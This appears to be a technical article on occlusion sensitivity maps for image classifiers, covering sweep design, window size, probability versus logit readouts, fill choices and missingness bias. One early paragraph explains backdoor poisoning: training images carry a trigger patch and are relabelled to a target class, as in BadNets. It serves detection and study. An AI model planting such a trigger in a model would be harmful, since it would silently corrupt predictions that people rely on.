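# Mapping an image classifier's sensitivity by perturbing one position at a time

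## Image classifiers and the idea of a perturbation sweep

A perturbation sweep measures where in an image a classifier is sensitive. The experimenter makes one kind of change, such as covering a small square with grey, at one position after another, then runs the classifier on each altered copy and records how much its response changes. These measurements, arranged by position, form a sensitivity map. Researchers use such maps to find out which part of a photograph a prediction depends on, what a unit deep inside a network responds to, and whether someone has tampered with a model. Mapping a prediction requires only the ability to submit images and read the scores.

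### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. A colour image 224 pixels on a side amounts to 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in red, green and blue. From these the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class c = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k)

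Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 5 to "dog", 3 to "cat" and 1 to "car". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Because all classes share the same denominator, a class's probability can fall even if its logit doesn't change. If the cat logit rises to 5, the dog probability drops to 0.495, although the dog logit is still 5.

In much of the work on sweeps, a convolutional network maps pixels to logits. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe how the filter slides across its input. At each location, the network multiplies every weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The weights are the same at every location.

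The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), for example, has a first layer that applies 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels to a 224-pixel image, moving two pixels at a time. A rectified linear function (ReLU) replaces negative results with zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 numbers. Further layers repeat much the same operations until 256 maps of 6 × 6 remain. These 9,216 numbers are the input to every unit in the first of the fully connected layers, which lead to the softmax.

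Each number in a feature map is the activation of one unit, which depends only on a region of the image called its receptive field. After one 3 × 3 convolution the field is 3 × 3 pixels, and after three it is 7 × 7, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) calculates. Pooling and larger steps widen it faster. These sizes are upper limits. In practice, pixels near the centre have the most influence because they reach the unit by many more paths through the network than pixels at the edge do. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that in a plain stack of n convolutional layers, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. The effective field, where most of the influence lies, grows only in proportion to √n, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, although training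 can enlarge the effective field. In a sweep, a change outside a unit's theoretical field therefore cannot affect its activation, and a change near the field's border will usually affect it very little.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches P pixels wide, giving N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives N = 196. The model turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the start of the sequence. Layers of self-attention then mix information among the vectors, and the model computes the logits from the classification token's final state. Any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, unlike in a convolutional network, where early layers have small receptive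 fields.

An attacker can also make a classifier depend on a chosen feature of the input, called the trigger, that causes a chosen wrong output. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, or trojan. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives BadNets as the first example. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to images carrying the patch. Clean test images contain no trigger, so good accuracy on them is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

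### One formula, four choices

A single expression covers every sweep:

S(p) = R(f, x) − R(f, x changed at p)

Here f is the model, x the starting image, p the position and R the readout, the quantity the experimenter records. S(p) is positive where the change lowers the readout. If the readout is the score for "labrador" and covering the dog's head gives a large positive value, the score depended on the head. A negative value would mean that covering the head raised the score. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, colour the two cases red and blue. When a sweep adds something to an image to provoke a response, the interesting values are negative, so an experimenter may prefer to flip the sign.

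When the change is a covered patch and the readout is a class logit, the formula is the definition of occlusion given in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). That paper surveys attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its contribution to an output. Sarpong and Commey hold that no such method is free of assumptions. A sweep involves assumptions in four places.

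- The starting image may be a photograph or a default image, for instance an all-black one.
- The change may hide what is there or insert something new. Hiding requires a fill, such as grey or blur, and a window size.
- The grid fixes the positions. Its main parameter is the stride, the distance the window moves between one position and the next.
- The readout may be a probability, a logit, or the activation of a unit inside the network.

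Each of these choices matters. Suppose that covering some patch raises the cat's logit from 3 to 5 in the example above and leaves the dog's unchanged. S at that position is 0.37 if the readout is the dog's probability, but zero if it is the dog's logit. Both values are correct, but the first measures competition between classes and the second measures the evidence for a single class.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a similar list for a much larger family of methods that assess a feature by the effect of removing it. It defines each method by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results. A sweep makes the last choice in the simplest way, by altering one position at a time and leaving the rest intact.

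Different settings of the four choices produce three kinds of map.

| Map of | Starting image | Readout | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image's prediction | One photograph | Probability or logit of a class | Which parts of this image does this prediction depend on? |
| One internal unit | One photograph, or several | Activation of the unit or of its feature map | Where, and to what, does this unit respond? |
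| A whole model | A default image, or many photographs with their maps averaged | Any output, often all classes | Where is the model sensitive, apart from any one photograph? |

The same altered images can be used to measure more than one readout. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded both the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one feature map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups both readouts under "input modification", a class of methods that treats all the layers before the readout as a black box.

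The answers from one kind of map do not carry over to another. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) lists as one drawback of occlusion that it analyses a single image at a time and yields nothing that generalises beyond that image. A map of the whole model is meant to overcome this limit, but it has its own difficulties. An all-black image is still one particular image, and a network may respond quite differently to a patch on a black background than to the same patch on a street scene. Averaging over photographs avoids that problem but blurs any dependence whose position varies between photographs. If the decisive object is on the left in half the photographs and on the right in the other half, the average map shows two weak regions, although each photograph's own map shows one strong region.

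### What a map costs

Every position needs its own run of the network, a forward pass. The number of positions follows from the arithmetic that Dumoulin and Visin give for sliding a filter. For an image i pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and a stride of s, the window fits in

floor((i − k) / s) + 1

places along each side, where "floor" means rounding down. A 32-pixel window on a 224-pixel image at stride 16 has 192/16 + 1 = 13 places per side, so the map takes 13 × 13 = 169 passes. At stride 2 there are 97 places per side and 97 × 97 = 9,409 passes, about 56 times as many. (The unaltered image needs one more pass in either case.) Fleuret's slides use exactly this window and a stride of 2, on a convolutional network called VGG19. The rounding matters when the stride does not divide evenly. At stride 20 the window stops 12 pixels short of the far edge, and the sweep never tests that strip.

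The extra passes add less detail than the finer grid suggests. At stride 2, neighbouring windows share 30 of their 32 columns, so they hide nearly the same pixels and their values will usually be close. The map gets smoother, but the window size still limits how small a detail it can isolate. With a vision transformer, the stride also affects whether the windows line up with the patches. A 32-pixel window aligned with 16-pixel patches covers exactly four of them, but it overlaps nine when shifted by eight pixels in both directions. Hiding the patches one at a time takes 14 × 14 = 196 passes.

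Each pass produces the logits of all classes and the activations of all units, so a single sweep can supply a map for every class and unit, and this requires only extra storage. The passes are also independent, so a computer can process them in batches. However, each new photograph needs its own sweep. Averaging the maps of a thousand photographs at stride 2 takes about 9.4 million passes, whereas a sweep over one default image takes 9,409 for each inserted stimulus.

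### Finite changes and gradients

There is a much cheaper way to get a number for every pixel. The gradient of the readout states how fast it would change, per unit of change in each pixel, if that change were infinitesimally small. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, delivers the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass. The gradient and the sweep are closely related. If the sweep replaces each pixel value x_i inside the window by a fill value r_i, then to a first approximation

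S(p) ≈ sum over pixels i in the window of (x_i − r_i) × ∂R/∂x_i

and for a readout that is linear in the pixels the two sides are equal. Neural networks are not linear, and the approximation can fail completely when a unit is saturated, meaning that its output has reached a ceiling.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and a gradient map would mark the input as irrelevant. A sweep that replaces 2 by 0 records f(2) − f(0) = 1, the entire output. A smaller step can miss the effect too. Replacing 2 by 1.5 gives zero because the output is 1 at both points.

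Saturation also occurs in full-sized classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled photographs from black to full brightness and tracked the scores of Inception, a convolutional network. For most of the images, the score had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. The logits of the top class flattened too, so the softmax was not the cause. The gradient at full brightness can therefore be a poor guide to how the network reached its answer.

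Even a finite change to one input can fail to reveal that input's contribution. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a unit whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. If both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. A sweep alters one position at a time, so it gives both inputs a score of zero, even though setting both to 0 together would reduce the output to 0.

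### Two senses of "attend"

People often say that a map shows what a classifier "attends to". For a sensitivity map, the phrase can only mean that the output depends on a region, so altering that region changes the readout. "Attention" also has a technical meaning in transformers, where attention weights are internal numbers that determine how much each vector draws on each of the others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often present these weights as explanations, for example by plotting the last layer's attention from the classification token to the patches.

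Attention weights are a poor substitute for measuring dependence. By the last layer, each vector already mixes information from many patches, and some information bypasses attention through the network's shortcut connections. For this reason, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends using attention maps only as qualitative pictures. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention patterns can accompany nearly the same prediction.

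*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) measures the gap. Its test blanks out the 196 patches of an image in order of supposed importance, once starting from the most important and once from the least. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. A good ranking gives a large difference, and a random one should give about zero. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, came last of four methods on all three datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it scored 0.27, against 0.38 for the best method, which was the paper's own. On a two-class set drawn from the VOC collection, it scored 0.15 against 0.46. Both rollout scores are above zero, so attention does carry some information about what the output depends on. Because the test deletes patches, it measures how well a map ranks them by their effect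 on the output, and an attention map can score poorly even if it records the attention weights accurately.

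## Covering parts of an image and watching the prediction

A classifier can label a photograph correctly for the wrong reason. If most training images of boats also contain water, a network may learn to recognise the water instead of the boats, and its accuracy on similar test images would not reveal this. Zeiler and Fergus designed their occlusion experiment to test whether their network locates the object in a photograph or just uses the surrounding context.

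### Three photographs and a grey square

They slid a grey square across three test photographs and ran the network on each altered copy. If the network relied on the surroundings, covering the object should make little difference. For each photograph they drew three maps, with one entry per position of the square:

- the probability of the correct class
- the most probable label
- the total activation of one feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer. They took the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph and summed its activations over all locations.

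The first photograph shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The layer-5 feature map with the strongest response to this photograph responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the activity in that feature map and the probability of "pomeranian" fell. The label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was in view. The label map shows which class became the most probable, which the probability map alone would not have shown.

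In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map and the classifier were sensitive to different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the classifier's answer depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the most active one isn't necessarily the most important to the winning class.

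They concluded that the examples "clearly show" the model localising objects, which is more than three chosen photographs can support. Even if they had drawn the three at random and all had come out well, a failure rate as high as 63% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Dependence on a car's wheel is also weak grounds for saying that the network localises objects. The photographs do establish that the network can depend on the object, and that its most active feature map can be a poor guide to what decides the label. One clear counterexample is enough for the second point, and they had two.

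Fleuret ran the same kind of sweep with VGG19 on pictures of a dog, an elephant, a penguin and a car. The dog's head and the elephant's ears mattered most in their pictures, but in the penguin picture the ice mattered most, and the penguin itself hardly mattered.

### The procedure

The whole algorithm fits in six steps.

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and store the readout, for instance the probability of "pomeranian".
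2. Choose a window size, a stride and a fill. (Zeiler and Fergus used plain grey. Other fills can give quite different maps.)
3. Copy the image, overwrite the pixels in the window at the first position, run the network and store the new readout.
4. Move the window by one stride and repeat with a fresh copy, so that only one patch is ever hidden.
5. Subtract each new readout from the original one.
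6. Turn the grid of differences into a picture that fits over the image.

The last step needs care because windows usually overlap, so a pixel can lie under several of them. The MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* makes a grid with one cell for each window position, then enlarges it to the size of the image, with or without smoothing. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, assigns each pixel the average difference over all the windows that covered it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses the same averaging with a 5 × 5 window at stride 1, so every pixel away from the border receives the mean of 25 measurements.

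These two ways of drawing the map give different pictures from the same data. Suppose a window three pixels wide moves along a single row of pixels with a stride of 1, and the readout depends on only one pixel, falling by 1 whenever the window covers it. If each difference is placed at the centre of its window, the map shows a flat block three pixels wide. Averaging gives 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3, which is wider but peaks at the pixel the readout depends on.

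Adding up the differences instead of averaging them can create a pattern unrelated to the classifier. According to the documentation of XAITK's *SlidingWindow*, a tool from another library, coverage is uneven when the stride does not divide the window size. With its default window of 50 pixels and stride of 20, a pixel lies under two or three windows along each axis, or four to nine in total. A plain sum would show this unevenness as a grid. If the stride is larger than the window, some strips of the image are never hidden, and Captum rejects such settings.

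Borders cause a similar problem. A window that extends past the edge of the image hides fewer pixels, so a map can fade towards the border for that reason alone. Captum continues until it has covered the whole image, even if the last window sticks out. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel window and a stride of 9. On a 224-pixel image, this gives 21 positions per side and 441 passes, with the window at the last position on each side cut to 44 pixels. If every window had to fit completely, there would be 20 positions per side. The MATLAB function can also centre its first window on the corner of the image, which leaves three quarters of the window outside.

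### Negative values and reversed signs

If hiding a region raises the score, the region's value is negative, and it is often evidence for another class. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* gives the example of a dog called Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, has no class for this cross, and its top prediction was "miniature poodle", at only 23%. Laika's head, back and ears supported that label, while her mouth and legs had negative values. In a second map, for "Tibetan terrier", her mouth and ears supported that class.

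The maps suggested that the classifier would label a picture dominated by Laika's face as a Tibetan terrier. It gave that label to a second photograph of this kind, and the new map again linked the label to the nose and mouth. One more picture of the same dog is weak evidence, but it did test the maps, since the prediction could have failed.

A negative value does not always point to a rival class in this way. The fill itself may look like something the network associates with the class. If the readout is a probability, a rival's logit may have fallen while the class's own logit stayed the same.

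The sign of the map varies across software. Version 0.4.0 of MONAI, a library for medical imaging, returned the drop in probability, so high values marked important regions. From version 0.5.0 on, MONAI returns the network's output on the covered image, so low values mark important regions. The likely reason for the change is that the newer version also returns a map of the most probable label, like the one Zeiler and Fergus drew, and finding that label requires the outputs for all classes rather than the differences. Subtracting the new map from the output on the uncovered image restores the usual sign.

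Colours vary too, so a reader who knows only one convention can read a map backwards. Fleuret and MathWorks use red for regions that lower the score when hidden. *Grad-CAM* (2016), best known for its gradient-based attribution method, uses blue for such regions in its occlusion maps.

### Window size

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made two black 224-pixel images, one with a tennis ball 19 pixels wide and the other with a ball 84 pixels wide. They swept both images with windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the large ball, the three smallest windows produced blank maps. Even the 29-pixel window hides at most about 15% of the ball, and the network could evidently recognise it from what remained visible. For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the window until it was much larger than the ball.

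That growth occurs because, at stride 1, a window k pixels wide touches an object w pixels wide at k + w − 1 positions along a row. For the 19-pixel ball, this is 23 positions with the smallest window and 71 with the largest, nearly four times the width of the ball. Large windows also merge nearby features. If two small features lie 20 pixels apart, a 32-pixel window hides both at 12 positions along the row, and the value at those positions reflects their combined effect. Adjusting the colours or contrast afterwards cannot separate them.

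On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, Bansal and colleagues compared maps from the 29-pixel window with maps from the other four sizes. Changing the window size altered the maps more than changing the settings of two other attribution methods altered theirs. Even going from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, which left the maps looking almost identical, changed the score for how well a map located the main object by about 10% of its mean. Comparisons between attribution methods often rely on such scores, so a narrow lead over a sweep with one window size is weak evidence that a method is better.

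Recommended window sizes are based mostly on how the maps look. *Grad-CAM* compared windows from 10 to 90 pixels on maps for "tiger cat" and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. MathWorks sets the window to 20% of the image width and the stride to 10%, which is 45 and 22 pixels for a 224-pixel image. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the maps focused on the main subject only when the windows were large. But a map that matches the subject's outline is not necessarily more accurate, because the network may depend on something else.

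Recent work describes the same trade-off but doesn't remove it. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) moved half-overlapping windows of 50 samples along recordings of brain activity. It notes that larger windows can blur local patterns and smaller ones may fail to disturb features spread over time. *PhaseWin* (2026), a method that searches for the most important image regions, did badly on a few noisy images because the segmentation was too fine and split the evidence into fragments. Merging the fragments into larger regions restored most of its performance.

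Nobody knows the size of the decisive feature in advance, so sweeping with several window sizes is safer than using one. On a 224-pixel image, windows of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, each moving by half its width, take 729 + 169 + 36 = 934 passes, about a tenth as many as a 32-pixel sweep at stride 2. A region that stands out only under the largest window probably holds a large feature, or several features that can substitute for one another.

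### Probability or logit

The readout can change a map as much as the window does. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the margin m, its logit minus the logit of the other class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The curve is steep around m = 0 and almost flat where the network is confident, so the same drop in the margin changes the probability much more near m = 0. Each row below shows a patch that lowers the margin by 2.

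| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |

The last drop is about 30 times as large as the first. A probability map of a confident prediction can look nearly blank even though hiding the patches removed a lot of evidence. In an average of probability maps from many photographs, those with uncertain predictions will dominate.

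All positions in one photograph start from the same margin, so with two classes the probability and the margin rank them identically, but the relative sizes of the drops differ. Suppose the margin starts at 6 and three patches lower it by 1, 2 and 4. The probability falls by 0.004, 0.016 and 0.117, so the third patch looks 28 times as important as the first instead of four times. This makes probability maps of confident predictions look more sharply focused than the underlying evidence.

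A logit avoids this distortion but does not show how the class compares with the others. Hiding the Pomeranian's face may have lowered the "pomeranian" logit, raised the "tennis ball" logit, or both. A probability map cannot distinguish these cases, but recording both logits can. If a model provides only probabilities, log(p / (1 − p)) also avoids the flattening at high confidence. It equals the difference between the two logits when there are two classes, and the class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other logits when there are more.

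Implementations differ in whether they map probabilities or the scores before softmax. Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, as did *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. *Occlusion sensitivity*, from the documentation of Xplique, another attribution library, defines the map on the score before softmax. The later MONAI code has an option to convert outputs to probabilities, but it oddly chooses the conversion by the number of colour channels in the input, so two maps from the same function can measure different things. It applies a sigmoid for a greyscale scan, which treats each class separately, and a softmax for a colour image, which makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes.

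The best readout depends on the question. The margin over the runner-up is the most direct choice for learning why the classifier chose this label, and a logit is suited to learning what counts as evidence for one class. Probability is appropriate when someone will act on it directly, for example when a clinic refers every patient above a threshold.

### Cheaper sweeps

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that perturbing every pixel separately can take several hours for one image. Much of that work is redundant because the altered copies are almost identical. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019) built a tool called Krypton that removes part of the redundancy without changing the map, described in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*. Krypton stores every layer's activations for the unaltered image and recomputes only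 those that a hidden patch can affect. If the first layer has 3 × 3 filters, a 16-pixel patch changes at most an 18 × 18 region of its output, less than 1% of a 224 × 224 feature map. The affected region grows from layer to layer, and the fully connected layers must be recomputed in full, so Krypton avoids less of the computation in deeper layers.

On VGG16, a convolutional network, this made the sweep 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor and 3.9 times as fast on a graphics processor. The gains were smaller on two other networks. A simple implementation on a graphics processor was slower than recomputing everything each time because it copied pieces of memory one after another, so the researchers wrote special code to copy them in parallel. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which an ordinary sweep does not. It would save little on a vision transformer, where any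 patch can affect all the others from the first layer on.

Larger savings require approximation. Krypton can sweep with a coarse stride S₁ first, then return with the fine stride S₂ only to the fraction r of the image where the probability fell most. Compared with a fine sweep of the whole image, the number of passes falls by a factor of

S₁² / (S₂² + r × S₁²)

With strides of 16 and 4 and a quarter of the image revisited (r = 1/4), the speedup is 256 / (16 + 64) = 3.2. It cannot exceed 1/r, or 4 in this case, however coarse the first sweep is. Nakandala and colleagues combined this method with a second shortcut that limits how far a change can spread through the layers. On retinal scans, where the diseased area is small, the combination ran up to 34.5 times as fast as the ordinary sweep. However, the coarse sweep may miss a small decisive region, which the fine sweep will then skip.

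On very large images, the same idea can be applied at successively finer levels. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, first hide each of 16 large squares in turn. If hiding a square changes the logit by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level, they divide it into four, and they repeat this down to squares 8 pixels wide. If at most k squares need dividing at each of ℓ levels, the search takes at most 17 + 4kℓ passes. An image 8,192 pixels wide has eight levels, so following a single square through all of them takes 49 passes, while hiding every 8-pixel square would take more than a million. They use another 127 passes, each hiding a random combination of regions, to help rank the parts of the image that the search did not refine.

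Danese and colleagues also compared methods with the same number of passes. On artificial scenes with one target, the pixel their search ranked highest lay inside the target at least 99.5% of the time at every image size. For an ordinary sweep, this happened in fewer than 1% of the 8,192-pixel scenes. About 195 passes allow the sweep only a 14 × 14 grid, in which each window is nearly 600 pixels wide, while the targets measured 16 to 256 pixels. These scenes suit the search very well because all the evidence is in one place.

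The lead was smaller on real crops from slides of lymph-node tissue, at 1 percentage point for 512 pixels and 24 for 8,192. On whole slides of more than a billion pixels, the search took a median of 176 passes and ranked tumour patches above nearby healthy ones 95% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary coarse sweep. The search can miss evidence that occurs twice, because hiding either copy may not change the prediction, and it then abandons both.

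*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) replaces the repeated passes with one gradient. Using the first-order approximation from the previous section, it estimates the effect of covering each window from one forward and one backward pass. The method assumes that covering a region changes the input only slightly, and saturation remains a problem. Running real passes for a few windows would show how far off their estimates are.

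Some users replace the occlusion sweep with a faster method. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) needed maps of prostate tissue for pathologists. In *Beyond Occlusion*, they report that a sweep took 27 minutes for a slide of 1,499 tiles, while four methods that use the network's internal activations or send scores back through its layers took one to three minutes. They chose HiResCAM, which weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients, and cut the time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to two hours. HiResCAM also did better than occlusion in a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the prediction. However, one of the criteria for choosing it was agreement with the old occlusion maps, which a method could meet even if it reproduced the errors in those maps. The pathologist who reviewed the new maps found that HiResCAM picked up the known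 cancer patterns but produced many more false positives than CAM, a simpler method.

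## What should replace the hidden pixels

Every occlusion sweep has to replace the pixels it hides with something. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, but a different fill can erase a region from the map or turn a drop in the score into a rise.

### The objection to the grey square

Critics of the grey square argue roughly as follows:

1. A sensitivity map should show how a prediction changes when the information in a region is missing.
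2. A grey square removes that information, but it also adds a colour and four edges.
3. The classifier's training images contained few such squares or none, so its response to them may be erratic.
4. Some of the recorded change may therefore come from the square itself, and the map gives no way to tell how much.

Whether a map should show missing information depends on its purpose. S(p) measures how the classifier responds to a grey square at p, which is appropriate if the concern is stickers on road signs or dirt on a lens. But most people use the map to find the evidence in a photograph, and the objection applies to that use.

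The edges that a mask adds show up inside a network. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) masked a square in a photograph of a dog and found a line of high activations along the square's border in an early layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They suspect that the jump in brightness set off filters that respond to edges.

Effects like this can change the classifier's output. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, slid a 53-pixel grey square across 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Even when the square was outside the box around the labelled object, it changed the probability of the class by 0.09 on average. When a generative model filled the square with plausible content instead, the average change was 0.04. The artefact may not account for all of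 the 0.05 difference, because grey also hides real background evidence, such as the water around a boat, which the generative model may paint back in.

How unfamiliar the square is depends on the classifier. Some training recipes put grey areas into the training images, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when they greyed out patches. Step 3 of the argument is largely false for such a model.

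A black square's own effect on the score can vary with its surroundings, since the square stands out on snow but hardly shows on asphalt. This variation can change the ranking of regions, whereas a uniform effect would only add a constant to the map. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), a black rectangle over part of a farmland scene, photographed from above, raised the score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The farmland still in view explains why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose.

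The objection therefore holds, but the size of the problem varies with the classifier, the fill and the amount hidden.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the errors that a replacement causes "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches instead. A transformer can process any number of patch vectors, so the experimenter can add the position information, delete the vectors of the hidden patches and run the remaining layers on the rest, so no fill is needed.

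With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions clustered in a few unrelated classes, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, most of its changed predictions were already far from the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old, as when "flatworm" became "sea slug".

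This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also ran ViT-S with black patches. It still did much better than ResNet-50, and dropping the patches improved it further, so dropping accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the pattern of black squares strongly affects accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all fractions of the image hidden, was 0.34 when they blacked out the most important patches first but only 0.18 when they chose patches at random, even though losing the important patches should do more damage. They explain that scattered squares resemble a maze or a crossword, while important patches lie next to each other and merge into one blob.

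An ordinary sweep alters the image much less than these experiments do. A 32-pixel window hides only 2% of a 224-pixel image, and a single square does not look like a crossword. The results are more relevant to methods such as LIME, which hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 altered copies each. The classifier assigned 20.5% of these 100,000 grey-masked copies to just three of its 1,000 classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under two colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would.

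With only a few classes, the bias can push every altered image towards the same wrong answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". They measure the bias, as Jain and colleagues did, by how far the class frequencies shift:

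bias = sum over classes c of q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of unaltered images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after masking. If the model labels half of the scans "healthy" before masking and 90% after, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, using natural logarithms. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking turned every "healthy" into "tumor" and every "tumor" into "healthy", the shares would still be one half each and the bias would be zero.

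### A grey fill on a grey object

An instruction to "fill with zero" is ambiguous. In raw pixel values, zero is black. Many programs first subtract the dataset's average colour, so zero then means that average, which for ImageNet is a medium grey. For some sensors, zero has no physical meaning, as Klotz and colleagues point out for thermal images.

Any constant replacement colour fails where the image already has that colour. Suppose a classifier recognises an obelisk as a dark shape against a bright sky, and its logit is 10 × (brightness of the sky − brightness of the stone). On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the sky is 0.9 and the stone 0.5, so the logit is 4. Covering exactly the obelisk with a constant of 0.5 leaves the logit at 4, although the logit depends on the stone's brightness.

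| Fill | Brightness | Logit afterwards | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 9 | −5 |
| White | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Sky | 0.9 | 0 | 4 |
| Average over stone and sky, equally likely | 0.5 or 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier and the photograph are the same in every row. Grey changes no pixels, so it would give zero for any classifier. Black gives a negative value because it makes the dark shape stand out more. With a grey window smaller than the obelisk, the map would be blank inside the obelisk and could show a response only along the obelisk's edges, where the window also covers some sky.

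Balasubramanian and Feizi found real cases of this. They masked objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and rearranged the quarters, which hides the same amount of the image but destroys the outline. For obelisks, which are mostly grey, and sunglasses, which are mostly black, the outline of the intact mask was a strong clue to the class, so a grey or black fill made the hidden object look less important than it was. Colour can also mislead in the other direction. With a black fill, ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Training on images with grey areas did not eliminate the dependence on the outline.

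More elaborate rules for choosing the colour don't solve the problem. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules with LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the average colour of each segment and the average of its neighbours. None ranked the band-aid as the most important segment.

Before running the network, one can find the windows that the fill would barely change by computing the average difference between the fill and each window's pixels. Where the difference is close to zero, the sweep doesn't test that position, and the map should have a gap there instead of a low value. A second sweep with a contrasting colour can provide the missing values.

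### Blur and noise

Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the colours and the rough shape. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the average probability of the right class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. A low value on a blur map can therefore mean either that the classifier doesn't use the region or that the blurred version still contains enough information for it.

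They also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran the results through the network Inception-v3.

| Fill | Still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
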